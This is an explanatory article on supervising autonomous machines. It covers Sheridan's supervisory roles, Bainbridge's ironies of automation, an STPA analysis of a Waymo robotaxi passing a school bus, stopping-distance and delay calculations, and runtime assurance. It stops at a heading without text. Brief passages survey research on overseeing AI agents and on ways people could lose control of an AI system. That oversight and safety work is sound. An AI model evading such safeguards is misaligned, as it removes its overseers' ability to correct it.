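# Human factors and control-systems design for supervising increasingly autonomous machines

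## What supervising an autonomous machine involves

Many machines now do work that people used to do by hand. Airliners hold their course and altitude, cars keep to their lanes, chemical plants regulate their own temperatures and pressures, and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on a computer) write and run software. In most of these cases a person still watches the machine and intervenes when needed. That person is the supervisor, whether a pilot, driver, control-room operator or user.

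Three disciplines affect whether an autonomous machine is supervised safely. Control engineers design the feedback, limits and timing. Human factors researchers study what a person can perceive and do. People management covers who supervises, how many machines each person supervises, and what training and authority they have.

### Supervisory control and its five roles

Engineers call the supervisor's work supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring an automated system that does the moment-to-moment work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report for the US National Research Council, traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize what happened for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer does both of the staff's jobs.

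Supervising an autonomous machine can be as simple as a lift attendant seeing a passenger coming and pressing the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. At the other extreme, the computer senses, acts and corrects itself for long stretches with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. Either way, the supervisor sees and acts through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may therefore be unable to tell whether the computer is checking the results of its actions or just carrying out commands.

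Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five roles. Imagine a person who oversees a dozen robots that carry shelves of goods to packing stations in a warehouse:

| Role | What the supervisor does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides what the machine should do, before it starts | Chooses which orders go first and which aisles to keep free for people |
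| Teaching | Gives the computer the plan | Enters priorities, speed limits and no-go zones |
| Monitoring | Watches the work and makes small adjustments | Follows the robots on a floor map and slows them near a busy station |
| Intervening | Breaks into the automatic operation | Halts a robot that is pushing a fallen box and steers it clear |
| Learning | Draws on experience to plan better | Sees that one junction jams every afternoon and changes the routes |

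The supervisor's roles repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop with little or no delay. After an intervention, the supervisor usually returns to teaching because the computer needs new instructions, which takes longer. The loop from learning back to planning is the slowest.

The everyday word "supervising" mostly suggests watching and stepping in, the middle of the table. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, says that how much people who direct drones and ground robots need to do either depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. If the warehouse supervisor forgets a no-go zone in the morning, the omission leads to an emergency stop later.

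In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take the same idea further for AI agents. Their example is an agent handling a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she may as well not have the agent, but if she only reviews overall patterns, she finds some harms too late. They argue that most supervision therefore has to consist of planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, with live intervention only under conditions she has set in advance.

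Baum and colleagues also point out a weakness in the analogy with staff. A manager can ask subordinates whether they understand why something matters, and correct them if they don't. Such a conversation isn't guaranteed to change what an AI agent does next, so the supervisor has to spell out purposes that a colleague would have picked up on the job. The argument is philosophical and they ran no experiment, but the difference they identify between delegating to people and delegating to software is real.

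### The feedback loop and the supervisor's picture of events

Control engineers describe all of this with one diagram. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a tutorial on a hazard analysis method, shows a controller that sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's beliefs about the state of the process, which it forms from feedback and other information. The control algorithm is the rule that picks an action given those beliefs.

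A thermostat shows how the parts fit together. When it is set to 20 degrees and reads 17, it switches the heating on. The room warms, the reading rises and the heating goes off. If the sensor is right above a radiator, though, the thermostat reads 20 degrees and switches the heating off while the rest of the room is still cold. The process model is wrong even though nothing has broken, so the thermostat takes an action that would be right only in a warm room.

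The warehouse has nested control loops. In the inner loops, each robot's software reads the robot's position and corrects its wheels many times a second. The supervisor controls a slower, outer loop, where the process being controlled is the whole fleet, including its software. If a robot loses radio contact and the floor map keeps displaying its last reported position, the supervisor can believe that an aisle is clear when it isn't and send another robot down it.

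When the controller is a person, human factors researchers speak of situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the relevant things around one. The supervisor sees that robot 7 has stopped.
2. Comprehension: understanding what they mean. Robot 7 is standing on the only junction that leads to the packing stations.
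3. Projection: anticipating what will happen next. In a few minutes the other robots will be queuing across a walkway.

For most purposes, one can treat situation awareness as the process model in a supervisor's head. Dividing it into three levels helps identify where the supervisor's understanding fails. For example, a supervisor who never saw robot 7 stop needs a better alert, while one who saw it but did not think it mattered needs to know more about the floor.

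### Cars that need a watching driver and cars that do not

Whether a machine needs moment-to-moment supervision depends on its design. The most familiar classification is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere and always). The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for supervision.

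At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to watch for the rest and supervise the system continuously. At Level 4 the system does the entire driving task within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. If it fails, it brings the car to a safe state (SAE International's "minimal risk condition") without human help. The person inside is a passenger and may be asleep. Level 3 is an awkward middle case, in which the user does not have to watch but must be ready when the system requests a takeover, the transfer of active control from machine to person.

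The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tells the public that at Level 2 of driving automation "you drive, you monitor", and at Level 4 "system drives, you ride". It also says that every vehicle now on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times.

In the SAE standard, the level applies to whichever feature is running, so the same car can require a person to watch the road in town and let them ride as a passenger on the motorway. The level describes the role that the design expects of a person, whatever that person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. A Level 2 label is therefore not evidence that the person required to supervise is doing so.

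Level 4 vehicles can still have human supervisors. SAE International's table of roles includes a remote dispatcher or assistant, who gives the vehicle advice or information while it keeps control of itself. But the vehicle can stop safely without waiting for that person, whereas a Level 2 car is not guaranteed to stop safely if its driver looks away.

### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

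A supervisor's job can get harder as the machine gets better. The classic argument for this comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Her *Ironies of Automation* (1983) deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Nobody designed these tasks as a job, and they can be an arbitrary collection with little support for the operator. Usually the operator monitors the automatic system and, when something goes wrong, takes over or calls someone who can.

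Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, at a rate that later studies have measured. Bainbridge describes how process operators move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators bring the output smoothly to its new value with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading is due to a fault in the plant or to their own clumsy last action.

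Taking over also requires knowing how the process works in general and what it is doing right now. Operators develop general knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She also noted that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and decides with minimal information.

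Operators take over from an automated system because something is wrong, which may call for unusual actions. They ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment, but automation tends to leave them out of practice and suddenly very busy.

The remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to take over the watching, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if the computer is there because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, the person cannot check in real time that it is making them correctly.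 Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

Her last irony follows from the others. The most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's studies and reports no original experiment. Its argument applies only where a person has to take over a process that cannot simply stop. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge says, the system should shut itself down, and much of the problem goes away. A Level 4 car that pulls over by itself follows the same logic. Where alarms are frequent, operators also get plenty of practice in their ordinary work.

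She also cites evidence that automation can help the person in charge. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots facing an aircraft emergency reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was flying. Her argument shows that a designer cannot count on a human backup without working out how that person will stay able to do the job, but it doesn't show that less automation is safer.

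### What each discipline asks

The difficulties Bainbridge describes involve more than one profession. Some concern the machine, some the limits of human attention and memory, and some the way an employer runs the plant. Safety regulators divide the subject similarly. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation safety agency, distinguishes technical, human and organisational factors and tells those it regulates to consider how these factors interact.

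Suppose the brakes on one of the warehouse robots are slowly wearing out. The software compensates by braking earlier, so deliveries stay on time and the floor map looks normal until the robot slides through a crossing that people use. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault in this way, by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

Control engineers ask whether the control loop can keep the system safe. They would want the robot to report how hard it is braking as well as its position, and to stop itself once its stopping distance passes a limit. These changes might well prevent this accident, but they cover only the faults that somebody foresaw. The supervisor must still handle all the others, with even less practice because even fewer problems come up in ordinary operation.

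Human factors examines whether a person can do that assigned part. The supervisor must pick out the brake warning among thirty others, understand it, and act before the robot reaches the crossing. A clearer display and a better alarm help with the first two, but they are little use if the robot takes one second to reach the crossing and the supervisor needs five to respond. Even a supervisor who fully understands the warning may leave the robot running if the company counts every stoppage against whoever ordered it.

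People management covers whether the organisation lets the supervisor do the job. This includes whether the supervisor has ever steered a robot by hand, has someone to share the watch, and may halt the floor without asking. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connects this with the importance of skill to people. A job of pure monitoring is boring but very responsible, and it gives no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires. An employer can do a lot about that with practice time, varied duties and real authority, but cannot train a person to see brake wear that no sensor reports.

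The division into three is a convenience, and real problems straddle it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human and organisational factors* treats human limits, job design, procedures, interfaces and management systems as a single field. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA, concluded in its 2015 report that finding a plant's weak points takes an integrated approach to people, organisations and technology. Bainbridge describes a small example from a preliminary study of control-room work by Ekkers and colleagues. Operators' feeling of achievement went along with a process that was easy to control, a good interface and a rich pattern of activities, which is to say with something from each discipline. (These were correlations with what operators reported about themselves, so they don't establish what caused what.)

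Some gaps remain even when all three disciplines are applied. Bainbridge concludes that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response is adequate, however expensive it is. If nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

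## Mapping who controls what and how control can fail

To judge whether a supervisor can keep a machine safe, people first need a map of who gives commands to whom and what each of them can see. A well-established way of drawing one comes from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, whose *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) described STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis built on it.

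### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In STAMP, an accident happens when the people and computers controlling a system fail to keep it within its safety limits. A broken part can cause this failure, but it can also happen when every part is working.

The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during descent. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software treated the noise as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the legs, sensors and software had all met their specifications.

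Human controllers can also act on a wrong process model, as the pilots of a Tupolev airliner did in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft landed so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which turn engine power into braking, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

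Older methods of hazard analysis mostly count failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part can fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. They then combine the probabilities. If two sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 landings, both fail on the same landing once in a million. But the general formula is P(A) × P(B given A), where A and B are the two sensor failures. If whatever makes one sensor fail always makes the other fail, the second factor is 1 and the spare sensor adds no protection.

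Real systems break the independence assumption in ways that are hard to spot. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

"Nothing failed" is true only of the lander's parts, since somebody failed to write the requirement. But that mistake can't be included in a count of expected failures, because nobody has a failure rate for forgotten requirements. A second computer running the same software would also have cut the engines at the same height. Leveson and Thomas accept that the older assumptions hold well enough for simpler electromechanical equipment, and STAMP still includes broken parts as one cause among others. In the Boeing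 737 MAX crashes, a bad sensor reading mattered because of what the flight software did with it.

### A robotaxi, a school bus and a remote agent

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi was coming the other way. The US National Transportation Safety Board released its preliminary facts in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

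The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

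The events are fairly clear, but any explanation of them is inference, because the NTSB had not determined a probable cause or issued a final report by early December 2026. The case is still a good one for working through the four steps of STPA.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders are not prepared to accept. Here the obvious one is the death or injury of a child. The analyst then lists hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. No child was hurt on 12 January, but a car moving past a loading bus is still a hazard because next time a child may step out. Defining hazards this way keeps attention on what designers can control, rather than on things they can't, such as whether a child runs into the road.

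Two hazards are enough for this example:

- H1: The car moves past a school bus that is loading or unloading children.
- H2: The car stands still where it blocks an emergency vehicle.

Reversing each one gives a safety constraint, such as "the car must not move past a school bus that is loading or unloading children".

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The car's movement along the street is at the bottom. The driving software is above it, commanding the car to go, stop or hold still and getting feedback from the car's sensors. The software also sends prompts to the remote agent, who answers them. The agent's feedback about the street comes through the car, so the agent cannot look round a passing van or wait at the kerb for a better view.

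The agent's place in the diagram is not obvious. Nominally, a remote assistant only advises the car, but on 12 January the car moved off after the agent's answer. Leveson and Thomas distinguish commands from information by purpose and authority. They add that confusing the two usually does little harm, because a bad message labelled as information will appear later in the analysis as a cause. Still, treating the answer as a command is useful because the analyst then has to ask straight away what happens if it is wrong.

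### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the four possible ways with an airliner's automatic brakes, which may fail to come on after landing, come on during a normal takeoff, come on too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Every entry has to state the context, since braking is dangerous only at the wrong moment. The context must also describe the actual conditions. "The agent answers 'No' because the lights look dark" mixes up the unsafe action with a possible cause of it, which the analysis covers later.

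Here is a partial table for Austin. The two entries dated 12 January happened, and the rest are possibilities.

| How it is unsafe | The agent's answer "No" | The software's command to hold still |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The bus has gone, but no answer comes and the waiting car blocks an ambulance (H2) | The car does not stop for a loading bus (H1) |
| Given | 12 January: the agent answers "No" while the signals are active (H1) | The car holds still in the path of an ambulance (H2) |
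| Wrong time | The signals come on after the agent has looked but before the answer arrives (H1) | The car brakes too late and ends up level with the bus (H1) |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single message | 12 January: the hold ends before the stop arms go in (H1) |

### Loss scenarios

The last step is to work out why each unsafe control action might occur. A controller can break down, follow a bad decision rule, receive a bad command from another controller, or have a process model that doesn't match reality. If the process model is wrong, the analyst looks at the feedback. It may have been false, late or missing, or it may have been correct and the person misread it. (STPA also covers good commands that never take effect, for example because a radio link drops.)

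The NTSB's preliminary facts do not include what the agent could see, or for how long. Several explanations fit. Strobing lights flash on and off, so a still picture or a very short clip might show them unlit. A vehicle passing between the Waymo and the bus could have hidden the stop arms. Four vehicles had driven past by the time the agent answered, which could have suggested that the bus was not stopping traffic. The agent may also have been rushed, which depends partly on how many cars each agent serves.

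The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" is correct if the answer to either question is no, and an agent who couldn't tell might also have chosen it.

Something in the software had made the car stop and send a prompt. After the agent answered, the car drove on, although the stop arms were still out. Apparently one word from a remote agent was enough to release the car without any further check. The missing check matters more than the agent's reasons, because without it any wrong "No" would get through.

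Waymo cars had passed school buses before for a different reason, which Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Each feature had a sensible purpose, but in combination the protection against something like H2 defeated the protection against H1.

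Waymo's fix gave staying put priority over getting out of the way, and every affected car had it by 17 November 2025. The Austin incident came eight weeks later. As Waymo describes it, the fix mainly corrects how the software weighs its own estimate that the car is in the way. The description does not address wrong answers from remote agents. Either problem can make the car end a hold too soon, and STPA requires the analyst to look for every cause of such an unsafe control action.

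### Managers and regulators as controllers

The control structure also includes managers, regulators and governments, who give commands in the form of budgets, rules and approvals. They too depend on feedback, and their process models can be wrong or out of date. Leveson used STPA to help design the controls on Ontario's public water system, up to and including government. She argues that organisations often drift into danger through small decisions and adaptations, without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

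Waymo's recall report shows one of these upper loops at work. Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix, and the last cars received it eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour, all from those eight weeks. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles, after also considering how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

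The regulator's loop had weaker feedback. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation in October, cites media reports as the prompt. Local authorities could only ask Waymo to stop operating when children are picked up and dropped off, which they did in a letter listing 19 incidents. NHTSA wrote to ask whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

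That belief was part of management's process model, and NHTSA is now checking it. In November 2026 the agency opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents came after the fix.

Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation requires a witness or a camera, and the first known case in 2025 drew no citation. The cars' own recordings of every encounter with a school bus would be a better test.

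### From unsafe actions to design requirements

Each unsafe control action and its causes can become a requirement. The NTSB has not yet issued its intended recommendations for this case, so all the requirements below are inferences. The table separates the facts behind them from the remaining assumptions.

| Requirement | Fact | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car keeps holding if its own sensors detect active signals, even after a "No" | It stopped by itself and left after the answer | Its sensors could still detect the signals |
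| The prompt asks separately about the bus and its signals, and offers "cannot tell" | One prompt covered both questions | The wording contributed, and the agent had no such option |
| The agent sees moving video long enough to show several flashes | The agent answered "No" while the lights were flashing | The agent's view was inadequate |
| The company checks agents' answers against recordings of school-bus encounters | Field monitoring found a case that drew no citation | The company was not already doing this, or did it too slowly |
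| Cars avoid school stops at pick-up times until the company knows why they pass buses | Local authorities asked for a suspension, and this incident happened at pick-up time | The added safety is worth the lost service |

The first requirement is the strongest, since it works whatever the agent's reason for answering "No". Its drawback is that a car that wrongly detects flashing lights will sit in the road, perhaps in front of an ambulance. A wrong "Yes" usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while a wrong "No" could kill a child, so it makes sense to require more evidence for going than for staying. How much more depends on how often each error occurs, and STPA does not estimate those rates.

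### Limits of the method

STPA deliberately omits probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, and an unsafe control action stays on the list even when a safeguard already exists. Omitting probabilities stops a team from dismissing a danger with a made-up figure for human error. It also means that a company with 300 requirements that can afford only 50 can rank them by the severity of the loss but not its likelihood.

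The lists get long. Ten controllers with five commands each produce 200 boxes like those in the Austin table, and a box can hold several entries, each with several causes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on using language models to help with STPA, describes such methods as labour-intensive. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA took much less time and money than older methods in the comparisons they know of, some of which were presented at MIT's own workshops on the method. They recommend starting with a coarse diagram and no more than about seven to ten hazards.

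The result also depends on who does the analysis. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to map a Dutch city's software for welfare decisions. There were only eight participants, but they helped identify hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision. Consistency is also a problem. When researchers tested STPA and two other systems-based methods, STPA identified the most risks, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

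Claims that STPA beats older methods come partly from its developers. Leveson compared her own analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a high-quality fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had made for the US aviation regulator, and judged hers more complete. Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes the traditional methods found, and more.

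Work by other researchers is favourable but less sweeping. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA with three other systems-based methods against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a single analyst applied each method, so the results could reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method's quality. The study also didn't test any traditional failure-counting methods.

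*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two comparisons for autonomous ships that both found STPA best at covering the most important hazards. It also cites a study of automatic car braking in which STPA, FMEA and two other methods each had advantages and disadvantages. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that STPA and FMEA focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. It makes sense to use both for a supervised machine, with STPA for software, people and their interactions, and failure counting for hardware with known failure rates.

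AI safety researchers have recently taken up the method. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, turned it into prompts for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system. Their work covers a simple control loop and does not fully address groups of interacting agents or systems that modify their own training. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match what a deployed model can do. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to the AI tools that help people carry it out. One hazard it identifies is a tool that emails out a safety report with unresolved errors.

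## Building in time to act, limits and automatic protection

A hazard analysis such as STPA produces requirements, many of which assign a task to a person. According to control theory, a person can do that task only if the fault shows in the feedback, an available action can correct it, and the correction arrives in time. If any of these conditions is not met, training and vigilance cannot make up for it, and engineers have to protect the system some other way.

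### Whether the supervisor can see the fault and correct it

Engineers call a system observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs over time. The warehouse robot with worn brakes starts braking earlier, and this shows on the floor map. A computer could work out the state of the brakes by comparing hundreds of stops, but a person watching dots on the map could not. A system can therefore meet the definition even when its supervisor can't see its faults, so designers have to judge observability from the display the supervisor actually has.

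A system is controllable if the available commands can bring it from any state to any other. A supervisor can manage with just one action that takes the system from the faulty state to a safe one, but that action has to work while the fault is present. If the brakes are worn, for example, a stop button that applies them is useless, but one that engages a separate spring-loaded brake still works.

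The supervisor also needs enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and derived it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from a game played on a table of outcomes. An opponent picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, which stands for a response. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet. Suppose that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, even a perfect player can't get the number of different outcomes below 9/3 = 3. If variety is measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

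Real responses often give the same outcome for several disturbances, and Ashby extends the law to cover this. If each response can turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. This is why "stop" is such a useful command. A halted robot is in much the same state whether the trouble was a fallen box, a lost map or a person in the aisle. An airliner in flight has no equivalent command, so its crew needs many procedures.

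Ashby also contrasts the tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of blows without any information about them, with a fencer, who has to see each thrust coming and match it. Supervisors are in the fencer's position, and their capacity to regulate can't exceed their capacity as a channel of communication. A remote agent who can answer only "yes" or "no" therefore has little control on a complicated street, however good their judgement.

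Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is a limited tautology and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. Ashby would accept the first point, since he writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment". The law is still a handy check, because a designer can list the disturbances beside the supervisor's possible responses and look for disturbances that have no response. This check doesn't show whether the supervisor will choose correctly or soon enough.

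### How far a car goes before it stops

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres every second. Suppose its software detects an obstacle and warns the driver, who then brakes. The times and braking rate below are illustrative assumptions. Two seconds would be a reasonable reaction time for a driver already watching the road, but people taking over from automation often need longer.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
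|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the software recognises the obstacle | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Display: the warning appears and sounds | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Human response: the driver notices, decides and presses the brake | 2.0 s | 63 m |
| Braking at 7 m/s² | 4.5 s | 70 m |
| Total | 7.0 s | 148 m |

The car travels almost as far while the driver responds as it does while braking. If the sensors first detect the obstacle at 100 metres, a car that brakes automatically stops after about 79 metres. A car that relies on its driver to brake has 22 metres left when the brakes come on, and hits the obstacle at about 58 mph.

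Designers can gain time with longer-range sensors or quicker warnings, but lowering the speed helps most because it shortens both the distance covered before braking, which is proportional to speed, and the braking distance, which is proportional to the square of speed. At 35 mph, the total drops from 148 metres to 57.

A car can stop in time only if vT + v²/2a is less than the distance to the obstacle, where v is the speed, T the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Otherwise a collision is certain. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already outside what they call the safe set, the states from which the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The safe set depends on the controller as well as the car, so the same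 car on the same road has a smaller safe set with a slow human at the brake than with a fast computer.

### Why late corrections make a system swing

Delay also causes trouble when nobody needs an emergency stop. Imagine a remote operator steering a vehicle over a video link. Let x be the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane. The operator steers back towards the centre at a rate proportional to the offset, but sees the offset as it was τ seconds ago:

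x'(t) = −K x(t − τ)

K is the strength of the correction. If K is 1 per second, the operator responds to an offset of one metre by moving the vehicle back at one metre per second. The offset shrinks smoothly to zero if there is no delay, but with a delay the operator keeps correcting after the offset is gone.

Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out what happens when K is 1. Rescaling time extends the results to any K:

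- If Kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the vehicle returns to the centre without overshooting.
- If Kτ is between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, it overshoots and swings from side to side, but the swings die away.
- If Kτ is more than π/2, each swing is bigger than the last.

One can check the π/2 limit by looking for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting x = cos(ωt) into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −K cos(ωt − ωτ) on the right. The two sides match if ωτ = π/2 and ω = K, so Kτ = π/2. A full swing then lasts four times the delay. The correction arrives a quarter of a swing late, so the operator steers hardest just as the vehicle crosses the centre line.

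Suppose K is 1 per second, a normal strength of correction, and the vehicle has been one metre right of centre for a while when the operator starts correcting. If the operator's pictures are one second old, the vehicle goes half a metre left of centre, then about a quarter of a metre right, and settles. If they are two seconds old, it goes 1.5 metres left, then 2.1 metres right, and is soon off the road.

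Steering more gently solves the problem but makes the vehicle slower to return to centre. With a two-second delay, K has to be below 0.79 per second for the swings to die away and below 0.18 to avoid overshooting. At 0.18, the vehicle stays off-centre for many seconds and reaches the next bend before it has recovered. It is usually better to let the vehicle steer itself and give the remote operator slower decisions, such as which lane to use. This is one reason to prefer remote assistance to remote driving.

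People don't behave exactly like the equation, because they anticipate, or make a correction and wait to see its effect. But anticipation requires a good model of the process, and a supervisor tends to lack one just after something strange has happened. Bainbridge's description of out-of-practice plant operators is consistent with this.

### Protection that does not wait for a person

When engineers calculate that a person would be too slow, they have several alternatives. The simplest is an interlock, which prevents two states from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift that can't move while its doors are open and whose doors can't open while it is moving. In the warehouse, opening the gate to the robot area could cut power to the robots' motors, without anyone having to notice a problem or make a decision. But an interlock covers only the combinations its designer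 thought of, and it blocks legitimate exceptions, such as when a technician needs to stand inside the gate to watch a robot move.

An independent shutdown system stops a process when a measurement crosses a limit. A chemical reactor might have one computer to regulate its temperature and a separate device, with its own thermometer and valve, to cut off the feed at 180 degrees. The separation matters more than the quality of either device, because if both rely on one thermometer and it sticks at 150, the computer keeps heating the reactor and the shutdown never trips.

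A shutdown is useful only if the machine has a safe state to go to. A car or a hovering drone can often stop somewhere suitable. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. The circling aircraft is safe only until it runs out of fuel, and even a stationary car may block an ambulance.

Runtime assurance is more flexible. The main controller, which may be a person or a program too complicated to verify, proposes a command. A monitor checks whether the system could still be saved after carrying it out. If so, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a simple backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly takes over.

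A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs one metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks. So when a closed crossing is 1.2 metres away, the backup system applies the brakes, whatever the main software commands.

The designer also has to decide when to return control to the main controller. If this happens as soon as the robot is back inside the limit, control may switch rapidly back and forth between the main controller and the safety controller. A latched design keeps the safety controller in charge until a condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem. Other designs never switch controllers. They change the proposed command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, which makes the motion smoother but takes more computing.

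Runtime assurance lets engineers concentrate their checking on the monitor and the backup, which are small, and they needn't repeat it each time someone updates the main software. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it adds to confidence in the main controller and doesn't replace that confidence. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If worn brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s², it needs two metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 2 m/s² acts too late.

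### The Boeing 737 MAX

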